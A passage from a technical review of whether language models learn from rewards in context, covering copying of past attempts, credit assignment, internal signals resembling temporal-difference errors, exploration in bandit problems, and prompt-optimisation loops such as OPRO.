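| All rewards set to zero | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
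| Instruction to try something different | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Tracked attempt placed first | 2.4 | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Tracked attempt placed last | 3.2 | 13.2 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Short thought before answering | 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

### How much the reward changes copying

With true rewards, the model copied the worst attempt less often and the best attempt more often than it did without rewards, as the reinforcement account predicts. Flipping the tracked attempt's reward reversed both changes. Kwon and colleagues call the effect small because attaching a reward changed ΔLOO by at most 0.058, which is 14 percent of the 0.416 that came from showing the worst attempt.

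That percentage comes from comparing a flipped reward with no reward, but the full effect of a reward is the difference between a low one and a high one. The worst attempt had a ΔLOO of 0.360 with its true low reward and 0.474 with a false top reward. The gap of 0.114 is 27 percent of the effect of showing the attempt. For the best attempt, the reward raised the replay rate more than showing the attempt did. Showing it raised the rate by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2.

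These replay figures are noisy. If 500 programs is the total for a condition, a rate of 3 percent has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. ΔLOO is more reliable because it is computed directly from the model's probabilities. On that measure, the reward has a modest effect in the right direction.

The model still made poor use of the reward. With true rewards, 30.5 percent of its programs matched one of the ten attempts, so it replayed the average attempt at least 3.05 percent of the time. It replayed the best attempt 3.0 percent of the time, no more often than average, whereas a reinforcement learner would have clearly favoured it.

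Position mattered much more for replay. When the best attempt came last in the prompt, its replay rate rose from 3.0 to 13.2 percent (14.9 in an appendix table). Adding five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8 percent. But the worst attempt stayed at 3.2 percent when it came last and 3.5 percent with five extra copies. A model that only copied the most recent or most frequent text would have copied the bad program too. The model favoured the good program because of either the reward or its own assessment of the code. Kwon and colleagues did not vary the position without rewards, which would have separated these explanations.

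On the log-probability measure, position and reward have similar effects. Moving the worst attempt to the end raised its ΔLOO by 0.106, and flipping its reward raised it by 0.114. The claim that position matters far more than reward therefore depends on the replay rates.

Telling the model to try something different barely helped, as about 30 percent of its programs still matched the history. Labelling every attempt a failure only reduced this to about 27 percent. Failures in the context may therefore lead a small model to repeat itself when the designer wants it to explore. GPT-4.1 seems to follow such instructions better, since its success rate in the Game of 24 rose and fell as Song and colleagues alternated between their two prompts.

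Two of Kwon's appendix results support the reinforcement account more than the main text suggests. In the first, the model wrote a short thought about the history before its program, and it copied the best attempt in 5.7 percent of cases and the worst in 1.3 percent. With true rewards and no thought, the two rates were almost equal. The model may have used the rewards in its thought, or it may have spotted the bugs by reading the code. Distinguishing the two would require a run with thoughts and no rewards. In the second, the prompt contained both the raw attempts and a written reflection on them. Only about 18 percent of the new programs matched the history, close to the 16.3 percent when the prompt contained no history. So a few sentences of analysis can remove most of the copying, even when the prompt includes raw attempts.

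### Damaged and irrelevant histories

To find out what makes an attempt useful, Kwon and colleagues took the final history of a full ICRL run and damaged or replaced the attempts in it. They damaged attempts by shuffling the middle parts of each one, splicing together segments of different attempts, or inserting a random token that broke the program's syntax. They replaced attempts with ten new ones that the model had written without any history, with attempts at other tasks, or with random but valid actions. The scores are averages over five samples from Qwen-3.5-9B.

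| History shown | MBPP+ (share of tests passed) | ScienceWorld (return) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| History of an ICRL run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Same history, shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Same history, spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Same history, random token inserted | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

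Damage made no detectable difference. On MBPP+ the standard deviations are 0.02 to 0.03, so the first five scores are too close to tell apart. Attempts at another problem halved the score, and random material reduced it further.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the surface form of an attempt matters more than its meaning, but their damaged programs still contain a lot of meaning. One printed example mixes two working programs that calculate Bell numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, a few lines at a time. The result doesn't run, but it still shows the right method (building a triangle of numbers) and most of the code for it. A model that can program could repair the code or reuse the method. Attempts at another problem, which keep the form of a Python program but lose the relevant content, were the ones that failed to help. The results on MBPP+ are therefore consistent with a model that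 takes useful pieces from its history, even if the code there doesn't run.

None of the histories beat fresh attempts in ScienceWorld, and on MBPP+ the spliced history beat them by only 0.001. In ScienceWorld, fresh attempts scored almost 10 points higher than the ICRL run's history, a gap nearly twice their combined standard deviation. This fits poorly with the reinforcement account, under which a learner's own history should be better than a set of unrelated attempts. It also fits poorly with the imitation account, because scores rose over episodes in Kwon's earlier runs, and better attempts should be better to copy. One possible reason is that a model copying itself fills its history with similar attempts, while fresh ones are more varied.

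### Which action earned the reward

The episodes in ScienceWorld have many steps, so the model faces temporal credit assignment, the problem of crediting actions for rewards that come later. Reinforcement learning researchers usually measure an action's contribution by its advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*V*(*s*) is the average return from situation *s* onwards under the current policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average return if the learner first takes action *a*. In the boiling-water game, walking to the kitchen earns no points, but the player must be there to switch on the stove. If players in the bathroom earn an average of 1 point from then on, and those who walk to the kitchen earn an average of 2, the walk has an advantage, *Q* − *V*, of 1.

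One-step coding tasks can't test temporal credit assignment, because the whole program is a single action and the test score arrives immediately afterwards. There is no earlier action to credit, so a learner with perfect temporal credit assignment would behave the same as one with none. A model might still work out which line caused a failure, but a score of 0.5 doesn't show where the fault is.

In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues shuffled the commands in the model's histories. In their example, the first and last commands stay in place and the middle three change order, so the player focuses on a potato twice in a row. The returns did not fall, which they take as evidence that the model does not follow an episode step by step. This suggests that the model mainly picks out useful commands.

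But shuffling had little benefit to remove, because the intact history scored −42.2, about the same as attempts at another task (−43.0). The shuffled histories also kept each action next to the state that followed it, so they still showed which commands the game accepted and what those commands did.

Kwon's prompt also made credit assignment difficult. It gave only the total return of each episode and required a single action with no explanation, so the model had to work out which commands deserved credit by comparing the totals of at most ten episodes, without writing anything down. Song's prompt shows the points beside each command, so the model only has to assign credit to steps like the walk to the kitchen. A better test would keep Song's format but move the points to the wrong commands, leaving each total unchanged. If scores fell, the model must have been using the points to decide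 which commands to repeat.

### Asking a model to assign credit

The 2026 method in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* gives credit assignment its own prompt. It works through one decision at a time:

1. The program takes a situation from an episode, together with everything that happened afterwards, including the rewards.
2. A second model, the reflector, reads this record and writes advice on what to do in that situation.
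3. The program adds the advice to the first model's prompt, returns it to the same situation and compares its action probabilities before and after.

The method estimates the advantage of an action as β log(π′(*a* | *s*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*a* | *s*)) plus a term that is the same for every action in that situation. Here π<sub>0</sub> is the policy before the advice, π′ is the policy after it, and the constant β sets the scale. An action that the advice made more likely gets a higher estimate. The method averages these estimates over several episodes.

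The researchers tested the method on a corridor of ten cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right end. The player has to fetch the key and then walk back to open the door. The corridor is small enough that they could calculate the true advantages exactly. The method needed about 10 episodes to match the accuracy that simple averaging of returns reached with about 1,000.

Much of that speed must come from what the model already knew, and the researchers also credit its pretrained knowledge. The prompt gave the goal as opening the locked door, and anyone who knows what keys are for can tell that fetching the key matters. The researchers did not test false rewards in the corridor, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the estimates depended on the rewards.

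A second result is more specific to credit assignment. The true advantages in the corridor showed that changing the policy would help most in two situations. One was picking up the key, and the other was an earlier point on the way to it, where the starting policy of Llama 3.1 8B often made a mistake. The method found both, but a model that was shown complete episodes and asked to name the critical moment found only the key. Finding the earlier one requires comparing what the policy tends to do with what it should do.

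The advice worked best in the situation it was written about. In a grid-world game in which the player must reach a named object, accuracy at choosing the expert's action was 7.2 percent higher when the advice was used on the episode it came from than on a different one. Direct ICRL depends on this weaker transfer between episodes, since the model has to use earlier episodes in a new one. The full method avoids this problem by training the model's weights on the estimates afterwards, so its final scores are weak evidence about a frozen model. Llama 3.1 8B can produce useful credit assignments when prompted to state them in words, but Kwon's one-action prompt did not allow this.

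### Attention heads that follow the reward

Even if a reward has little effect on a model's answers, it may change what happens inside the model. Song and colleagues found that 597 of the 2,048 attention heads in the last 32 layers of Qwen3-32B correlate with randomly assigned rewards. These heads were more common in the earlier of these layers, with about 30 of 64 heads per layer in the first six and about 12 in the last six.

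Thousands of tokens from the same passage are not independent observations, and counting each one separately would make weak correlations look far too certain. Song and colleagues avoided this by averaging the attention over the tokens in each attempt, so each attempt counts once. The attempts in a prompt aren't fully independent either, since more attention to one leaves less for the others. But because each reward was drawn separately at random, this should not create a false correlation between an attempt's reward and the attention it receives.

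However, the heads are not independent, because they process the same prompts and later heads build on the output of earlier ones. The number that pass the test by chance could therefore vary a lot between random assignments of rewards. Repeating the count with many reshuffled sets of rewards would measure this variation. Even with this variation, it seems very unlikely that 597 heads would pass by chance.

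The correlation is harder to interpret because the rewards were 1 and 10, and some heads may respond to the extra digit in "10" rather than to how good the reward is. One control would be to tell the model that 1 is the best possible reward. Only heads that track how good the reward is should then reverse their preference.

Song and colleagues also didn't disable any of the heads. A head can respond to a reward without affecting the answer. Testing for an effect would require disabling the 597 heads and checking whether the next passage improves less than it does when an equal number of other heads are disabled.

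### Signals that resemble temporal-difference errors

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did run tests of this kind on Llama 3 70B. They looked for a signal from standard reinforcement learning called the temporal-difference error. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return that follows each action. After acting, it receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s*′. The error is the difference between what it now expects and what it expected before:

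δ = *r* + γ max<sub>a′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The learner then adds a fraction α of δ to its old estimate, a method known as Q-learning. For example, suppose it valued going left at 4, received no reward and reached a state whose best action it valued at 10. With γ = 0.9, the error δ is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, and with α = 0.2 the estimate rises to 5. Going left gets credit although it brought no immediate reward, and repeated updates of this kind pass credit back from a reward to the actions that made it possible.

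To look for such a signal, Demircan and colleagues had to read the network's internal state, which in Llama 3 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers for each token at each of 80 layers. A single number usually takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Its training minimises

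‖*h* − *h̃*‖² + β‖*z*‖₁²,

where *h* is the original list, *h̃* is its reconstruction from the features *z*, and the second term penalises using many features at once. Each feature is then more likely to stand for one thing.

In the first task, each episode had two left-or-right choices. The first led to one of two places and earned nothing, and the second earned the reward. Llama 3 70B played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random actions in the first seven episodes of each run. It earned clearly more reward than chance, while Llama 3 8B did not.

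A Q-learning model predicted the larger model's choices best, with a misfit score of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a version that considered only immediate rewards. A model that predicted repetition of earlier actions scored 5,745, worse than chance, which counts against simple imitation in this task. Even the Q-learning model fit the choices only loosely. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices Llama itself made, guessing would score about 3,190, and the Q-learning model gave the actual choice an average probability of about 55 percent.

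Demircan and colleagues found a feature in layer 34 that correlated with the temporal-difference error at 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the error's variation. Any successful learner's errors shrink with practice, so a feature that merely counted episodes could also correlate with them. The researchers therefore included runs in which the rewards or the effects of the choices changed halfway through. In the runs they plot, the feature jumped at the change, as a temporal-difference error should.

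The researchers then set this temporal-difference feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not worsen the fit. When they set the temporal-difference feature to −10, later layers also represented the estimated values and errors less strongly. The feature therefore affects the model's choices, which no one has shown for Song's attention heads.

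In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning programs in a five-by-five grid. Its predictions of the same moves were better when the prompt gave the true rewards instead of random ones. This is evidence that the model used the rewards, though to predict another learner's behaviour rather than to choose its own actions. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off four unrelated features barely changed them.

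The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk between named points on a hidden map and predicted the next point. One feature correlated at 0.60 with the temporal-difference error of a program learning which points tend to follow which, compared with 0.18 for a plain measure of surprise at the next point. Switching the feature off lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. Temporal-difference errors are useful for predicting any sequence, so a model trained to predict text could acquire them without being trained to seek reward. Finding such a signal therefore doesn't show that the model is trying to maximise reward.

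Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately for each task, so they don't know whether Llama uses the same mechanism for all three. Sparse autoencoders also treat successive tokens as unrelated, although a network's activations change gradually over a text, and this may distort features that track a running estimate. The researchers have not traced how Llama computes the signal. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks trained for the purpose can learn temporal-difference methods, but Llama had no such training.

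These internal findings come from games with a few situations and two or four actions, where "left" and "right" have no value until a reward gives them one. In Kwon's coding tasks, the model already has strong preferences about what to write. Repeating the intervention on a programming task, with a feature that tracks test scores, would show whether the signal is missing there or exists but has too little influence to change the answer.

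## Exploration experiments in bandit problems

A learner can credit its rewards to the right actions and still settle on a poor one because it tried the alternatives too few times. Researchers measure this failure with multi-armed bandits, the simplest problems in which exploration matters. A bandit, named after slot machines, has *K* options called arms. Each arm gives a reward with its own fixed probability, which the learner does not know. In each of *T* rounds, the learner chooses one arm and sees only that arm's outcome.

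Pulling an arm does not change the rewards any arm will give later, so the learner does not need to plan ahead or work out which of several earlier actions earned a reward. It only has to track the rewards each arm has given and decide when to pull an arm it knows little about.

The usual score is regret, the reward a learner gives up by not always pulling the best arm:

Regret = Σ<sub>t</sub> (μ* − μ(*a*<sub>t</sub>)),

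where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(*a*<sub>t</sub>) is that of the arm pulled in round *t*. If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, every pull of the worse arm adds 0.1.

### The greedy rule and two better ones

The greedy rule pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. In the two-armed example, the better arm gives no reward on its first pull with probability 0.4, and the worse arm gives a reward on its first pull with probability 0.5. Both happen in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of runs, leaving the better arm with an average of 0 and the worse arm with an average of 1. The worse arm's average then drifts down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because the arm has given a reward once, so the learner never pulls the better arm again.

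These runs alone add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected regret in every round. The true failure rate is higher because runs that begin with a tie can fail in the same way.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

average + α √(ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the number of pulls so far, *N* is the number of pulls of that arm, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 1 and the worse arm alternates between paying and not paying. After one pull of the better arm and four of the worse, the better arm scores 0 + √(ln 5) = 1.27 and the worse arm scores 0.5 + √(ln 5 / 4) = 1.13. UCB therefore goes back to the better arm on the sixth pull.

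Thompson sampling gets a similar result through randomness. For each arm, it draws a random payout probability, with values that better fit the results so far more likely to be drawn, and it pulls the arm with the highest draw. If the learner initially treats all payout probabilities as equally likely, the better arm still has a one in six chance of being pulled next after its unlucky start. With both rules, the average regret per round falls towards zero over time, which the greedy rule cannot guarantee.

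### The language models of 2023

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on bandit problems. In their main problem, one of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated each set-up 10 or 20 times.

The 32 prompts combined five either-or choices. The task was either to press coloured buttons or to show advertisements to users. The instructions were either neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploring and exploiting. The history either listed every round or gave only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. The model either named one arm or gave probabilities from which a program drew an arm. It either answered at once or reasoned first.

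Total reward over 100 rounds was too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for two kinds of lasting failure. In a suffix failure, the learner never pulls the best arm in the second half of the run. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps pulling all the arms about equally often instead of concentrating on the best one. They measured evenness as the least-used arm's share of pulls multiplied by the number of arms, so 1 means perfectly even.

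| Method | Suffix failures | Evenness | Rounds spent on the arm with the best average | Median reward (0 = always a worse arm, 1 = always the best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, averages supplied | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
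| GPT-4, with hint, averages and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, even though it stopped choosing the best arm in half its runs. In many of the other runs it found that arm early and stayed with it, which gives a high reward over 100 rounds. When the researchers extended the runs to 500 rounds, more than 60 percent of them ended in suffix failure and the average reward fell far below that of both classical algorithms.

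Only the set-up in the last row avoided both kinds of failure. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that a model of this generation could explore, as long as a program summarised its history.

The evidence for that last condition is weaker than it sounds. In longer runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in 1 of 40 runs with the summary and in 5 of 40 when the same prompt listed every round. Chance would produce a difference like this about one time in five. GPT-4 also earned a higher median reward with the full list (0.65) than with the summary (0.54).

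### What changes when a program does the arithmetic

The earlier failures happened partly because the models could not reliably tell which arm had the highest average reward so far. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this skill separately. They gave models ready-made histories in which all five arms had been pulled equally often, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, and got worse as the histories grew longer and the averages closer, while GPT-5-mini was right every time.

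Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, measured how much a program can help a language model by doing the arithmetic. Their benchmark, BanditBench, includes 16 bandit tasks with 5 or 20 arms, in which the model recommends videos or clothes. They compared every pair of methods on every task over 30 runs. A method's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it earned significantly more reward than the other method, so a tie lowers the win rates of both.

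| What the prompt contained | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every past choice and reward | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Each arm's average and number of pulls | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Each arm's average and UCB bonus | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

UCB itself won 90.6 percent of its comparisons. The supplied statistics helped the two larger models and did little or nothing for the two smaller ones.

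In the last row, the model is given each arm's average and bonus, so it could play exactly as UCB does by adding the two numbers and naming the arm with the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 59.6 percent of its comparisons, so it must often have done something else. The help mattered more in a harder set of tasks, where the model recommended films to users with different tastes. Pro's win rate there rose from 7.1 to 64.3 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the version of UCB designed for such problems.

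Nie and colleagues also put five complete runs of UCB into the prompt as examples. This raised Flash to 50.2 percent, higher than with any summary, but did not help Pro. Flash may have learned in context to explore by imitating the examples, which requires no understanding of why UCB explores.

### A small change in the instructions

If models explore poorly because their prompts don't tell them to explore, changing a few words might fix the problem. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) compared two phrasings of the same goal. The implicit prompt was to maximise reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success". The explicit prompt changed "pulling the arm with" to "finding out which arm has". They tested both prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, using three- and five-armed bandits with random payout probabilities.

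With the implicit prompt, the models often committed early to a poor arm. The explicit prompt reduced regret significantly, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four. In two-armed tests GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling when the payout probabilities differed by 0.4 or more, but it fell behind when they differed by 0.2.

The smaller gap is much harder for any learner to detect. A learner needs about 11 pulls of each arm for the gap between reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to reach twice its standard error, and about 48 pulls of each when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. GPT-4 could follow an instruction to explore, but it did not explore for long enough. Since all four models are from 2024 or earlier, the study is better evidence about the effect of wording than about what current systems can do.

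### Reasoning models compared with people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit tasks that psychologists had already used with people. The first has two arms with fixed average payouts and lasts ten rounds. The second has four arms whose payouts drift over 300 rounds, so an arm that pays poorly early on may later become the best. The researchers tested three ordinary models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three that reason before they answer (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1).

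Statistical models fitted to the choices separated random exploration, which means choosing unpredictably, from directed exploration, which means choosing an option because one knows little about it. People do both. Reasoning increased the language models' directed exploration in both tasks and brought it up to the human level when payouts were fixed. When payouts drifted, the language models did not match people at directed exploration, although their regret came close in some cases. People had lower regret in the drifting task than both the language models and the classical algorithms. UCB is a weaker benchmark in that task because its guarantees assume fixed payouts.

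Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) split the problem differently in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. They use a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked in each round, and then names the biased one. The game is not a standard bandit, because only the final answer is scored and the tests neither earn nor lose points.

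The design allowed the researchers to split each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the results the player had collected. The inference loss is the gap between that figure and the player's actual success rate, and the sampling loss is the gap between that figure and the success rate of a perfect player.

A perfect player succeeds in 67.8 percent of games. The 50 people averaged about 61 percent, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Across the eight models run at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but all of them collected worse evidence than people did, and the difference was significant for all but one.

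This weakness differs from the greedy learner's. The best way to test buttons in this game is to press whichever one currently seems most likely to be biased. After a first red result, the pressed button has a 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5 percent chance of being biased, so the player should press it again. After a first green result, the chance is about 6 percent, so the player should switch. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Its sampling loss therefore reflects a failure to use the results to choose the next test, and is little evidence of how willing it is to try unknown options.

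### The names of the options

Classical algorithms ignore the names of a bandit's arms, but language models read them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) measured the effect of these names in a very easy bandit with three arms that pay 75, 50 and 25. In the main results the payouts have no noise, so one pull of an arm reveals its payout. The prompt gives the average reward of each arm so far.

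The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with four kinds of names for the arms. The names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), adjectives such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive", or descriptions whose value one can guess from general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for fields. In the helpful condition, the best arm had the good name. In the misleading condition, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

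Regret is scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. The table shows the results for the clothing recommendation task, with the helpful condition before the slash and the misleading one after it.

| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
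| Adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

UCB scored 0.15. A learner gets this score over ten rounds if it tries each arm once and then stays with the best, because it gives up 25 in one round and 50 in another, out of a possible 500. Gemini scored 0.15 with random strings and with adjectives, and Qwen came close with random strings. A learner that picks an arm at random and never leaves it would average 0.5, which is about what OLMo scored with random strings.

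With misleading ranks as arm names, OLMo chose the worst arm in every round. It always picked "Highest", which gave 25, and never tried "Lowest", which gave 75. With helpful names, the same behaviour produced a perfect score. A test that used only helpful names would have made OLMo look like an excellent learner, although it had learned nothing from the rewards. Each result comes from only ten runs, but that is enough to show a difference as large as the one between scores of 0 and 1.

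The sign of the reward also affected exploration. When the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more than with positive rewards, and the misleading names had much less effect. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward between −2 and 2. OLMo and Qwen were far more likely to try another arm when the reward was negative. Austin and colleagues attribute this to an expectation about scale learned from training text, in which positive scores usually mean success. A greedy learner that assumes untried arms are worth 0 would behave the same way, so the effect doesn't require anything specific to language.

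Warning the model that the names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and combining a warning with the instruction "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both prompts tended to reduce regret when the names were misleading and raise it when the names were helpful.

Under the Bayesian account, the arms' names are part of the prior. A learner that is sure "Highest" is the best arm has little reason to try the others, and a reward of 25 doesn't contradict that belief if the learner doesn't know what rewards the others give. The account explains less well why a model keeps this belief after a warning that the names may be false, when one pull would show whether they are.

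### Have reasoning models caught up with the classical algorithms?

On small bandits with fixed payouts and meaningless arm names, language models have nearly caught up with algorithms such as UCB. GPT-5-mini never misjudges which arm is ahead, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB when payouts had no noise and a program supplied the averages. But none of these studies repeated Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-armed test with a large 2026 model, so they don't show that such a model matches UCB over hundreds of noisy rounds when it has to read the full list of results.

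*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model beat the classical algorithms. Qwen3-4B, learning only from sentences such as "you earned a token", reportedly chose the best slot machine 89.2 percent of the time, against 51.1 percent for Thompson sampling. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that Qwen3-4B earned 11,150 tokens from 12,500 pulls, but always choosing the best machine, which paid 65 percent of the time, would earn only 8,125 on average. The other three models did worse than Thompson sampling and UCB.

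The gap is still wide when the best arm depends on the situation. In another test by Harris and Slivkins, the model received two numbers before each choice that determined each arm's reward. Linear regression, a standard way to fit a straight-line relationship to data, chose the best arm more often than any language model did, including GPT-5.2. This is unsurprising because the true relationship was linear. But regression also beat the models when the situations were descriptions of rooms and the relationship was not linear, although it chose the best arm only 70 percent of the time.

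Giving GPT-4 a Python interpreter raised its performance above GPT-5.2's in the numerical version. The experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours. Having a model write and run its own regression is sensible, but the learning from rewards then happens in the code.

### What a failure to explore shows

An agent may explore poorly and still learn from its rewards. The greedy rule uses every reward it receives, always choosing the arm with the best average so far, yet it stopped choosing the best arm in 48 percent of the runs by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. GPT-4 behaved almost the same way when a program supplied the averages. It chose the arm with the best average in 99 percent of rounds and stopped choosing the best arm in 60 percent of runs. Its only problem in that condition was exploration, so the result isn't evidence against the claim that reward makes the rewarded choice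 more likely.

With the basic prompt, however, GPT-4 chose the arm with the best average reward in only 52 percent of rounds, though it still stuck with single arms for long stretches. Either it was repeating itself for some reason other than the rewards, or it was misjudging the averages. The imitation account predicts repetition regardless of reward, since a history full of one arm makes that arm the obvious continuation. Models tend to stick with early choices in other tasks too. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tests models on search tasks with a limited number of tries, cites evidence that starting an answer with the first few tokens of a wrong one can significantly lower accuracy.

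If the history contained many pulls of a poor arm and a few pulls of a good one, a greedy learner would choose the good arm, while an imitator would choose the poor one because it appears more often. In the two-choice game of Demircan and colleagues, repetition explained the choices of Llama 3 70B worse than chance did, so larger models may not simply copy frequent choices when the game is simple.

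Successful exploration is also ambiguous evidence of reinforcement learning in context, because a program outside the model often does part of the exploring. When GPT-4 gave a probability for each arm, a program made the random choice. Monea and colleagues got varied guesses by showing the model a random part of its history. In the set-up that worked for Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the program calculated each arm's average reward, which is half of what UCB does, and the model decided when to try another arm. When the prompt also included the UCB bonus, the program had done nearly all of UCB's computation.

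Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, test a program that asks a language model several times to predict each arm's reward. The program averages the answers, adds their spread as an uncertainty bonus and pulls the arm with the highest total. One version had a regret of 2.6 on a film-recommendation task in which the reward depended on the wording of the text, compared with 10.2 for a standard linear bandit algorithm. When the reward was a linear function of numerical inputs, the linear algorithm did best. Simple bandit algorithms given the text as an embedding (a list of numbers) were at least as accurate as the methods based on language models, at a fraction of the cost.

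Language models are more useful for deciding which options to consider. Harris and Slivkins had models suggest a few candidates from a very large set, such as films for a viewer or titles for a paper with a given abstract, and then used an ordinary bandit algorithm to find the best of them. For films, this worked far better than choosing the candidates by genre. The model never had to learn from a reward, because it only suggested plausible options and the algorithm learned which was best.

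## Loops in which a program keeps the best attempts

In many systems that improve with a frozen language model, an ordinary program chooses which of the model's proposals to keep, as the search account describes. The simplest such program is a hill-climber, which keeps one solution, tries a variation on it, and switches to the variation only if it scores higher. The score can never fall, but the search can get stuck when every small change lowers it, even if a much better solution exists.

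A classical hill-climber makes random changes. Suppose one in a hundred of these is an improvement, while a language model that understands the problem finds an improvement in one of every five tries. The model's loop will improve about twenty times faster, even if the model does not use the scores. Rapid improvement may therefore come from what the model already knew, from building on the solutions the program shows it, or from using the scores, and only the last of these supports the claim that the model performs reinforcement learning in context.

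### Optimization by prompting

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced a loop of this kind called optimization by prompting (OPRO). Its main use was to find an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", that helps a second model answer questions correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words, it runs as follows:

1. The program writes a prompt with the 20 best instructions so far and their scores, from lowest to highest, followed by three example problems.
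2. The prompt asks for an instruction that is "different from the old ones and has a score as high as possible". The program sends it eight times and gets up to eight new instructions.
3. The second model answers about 260 training problems with each new instruction. The percentage it gets right is the instruction's score.
4. The program adds the new instructions and scores to its list and goes back to step 1, for 200 steps.

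In one run, two versions of Google's PaLM 2 filled the two roles. These are some of the improvements along the way:

| Step | Instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Let's solve the problem" | 60.5 |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2 |
| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3 |
| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9 |
| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2 |
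| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 |

The first six steps, with at most 48 new instructions, gained 17.7 points. The next 101 steps, with about 800 instructions, gained another 2.

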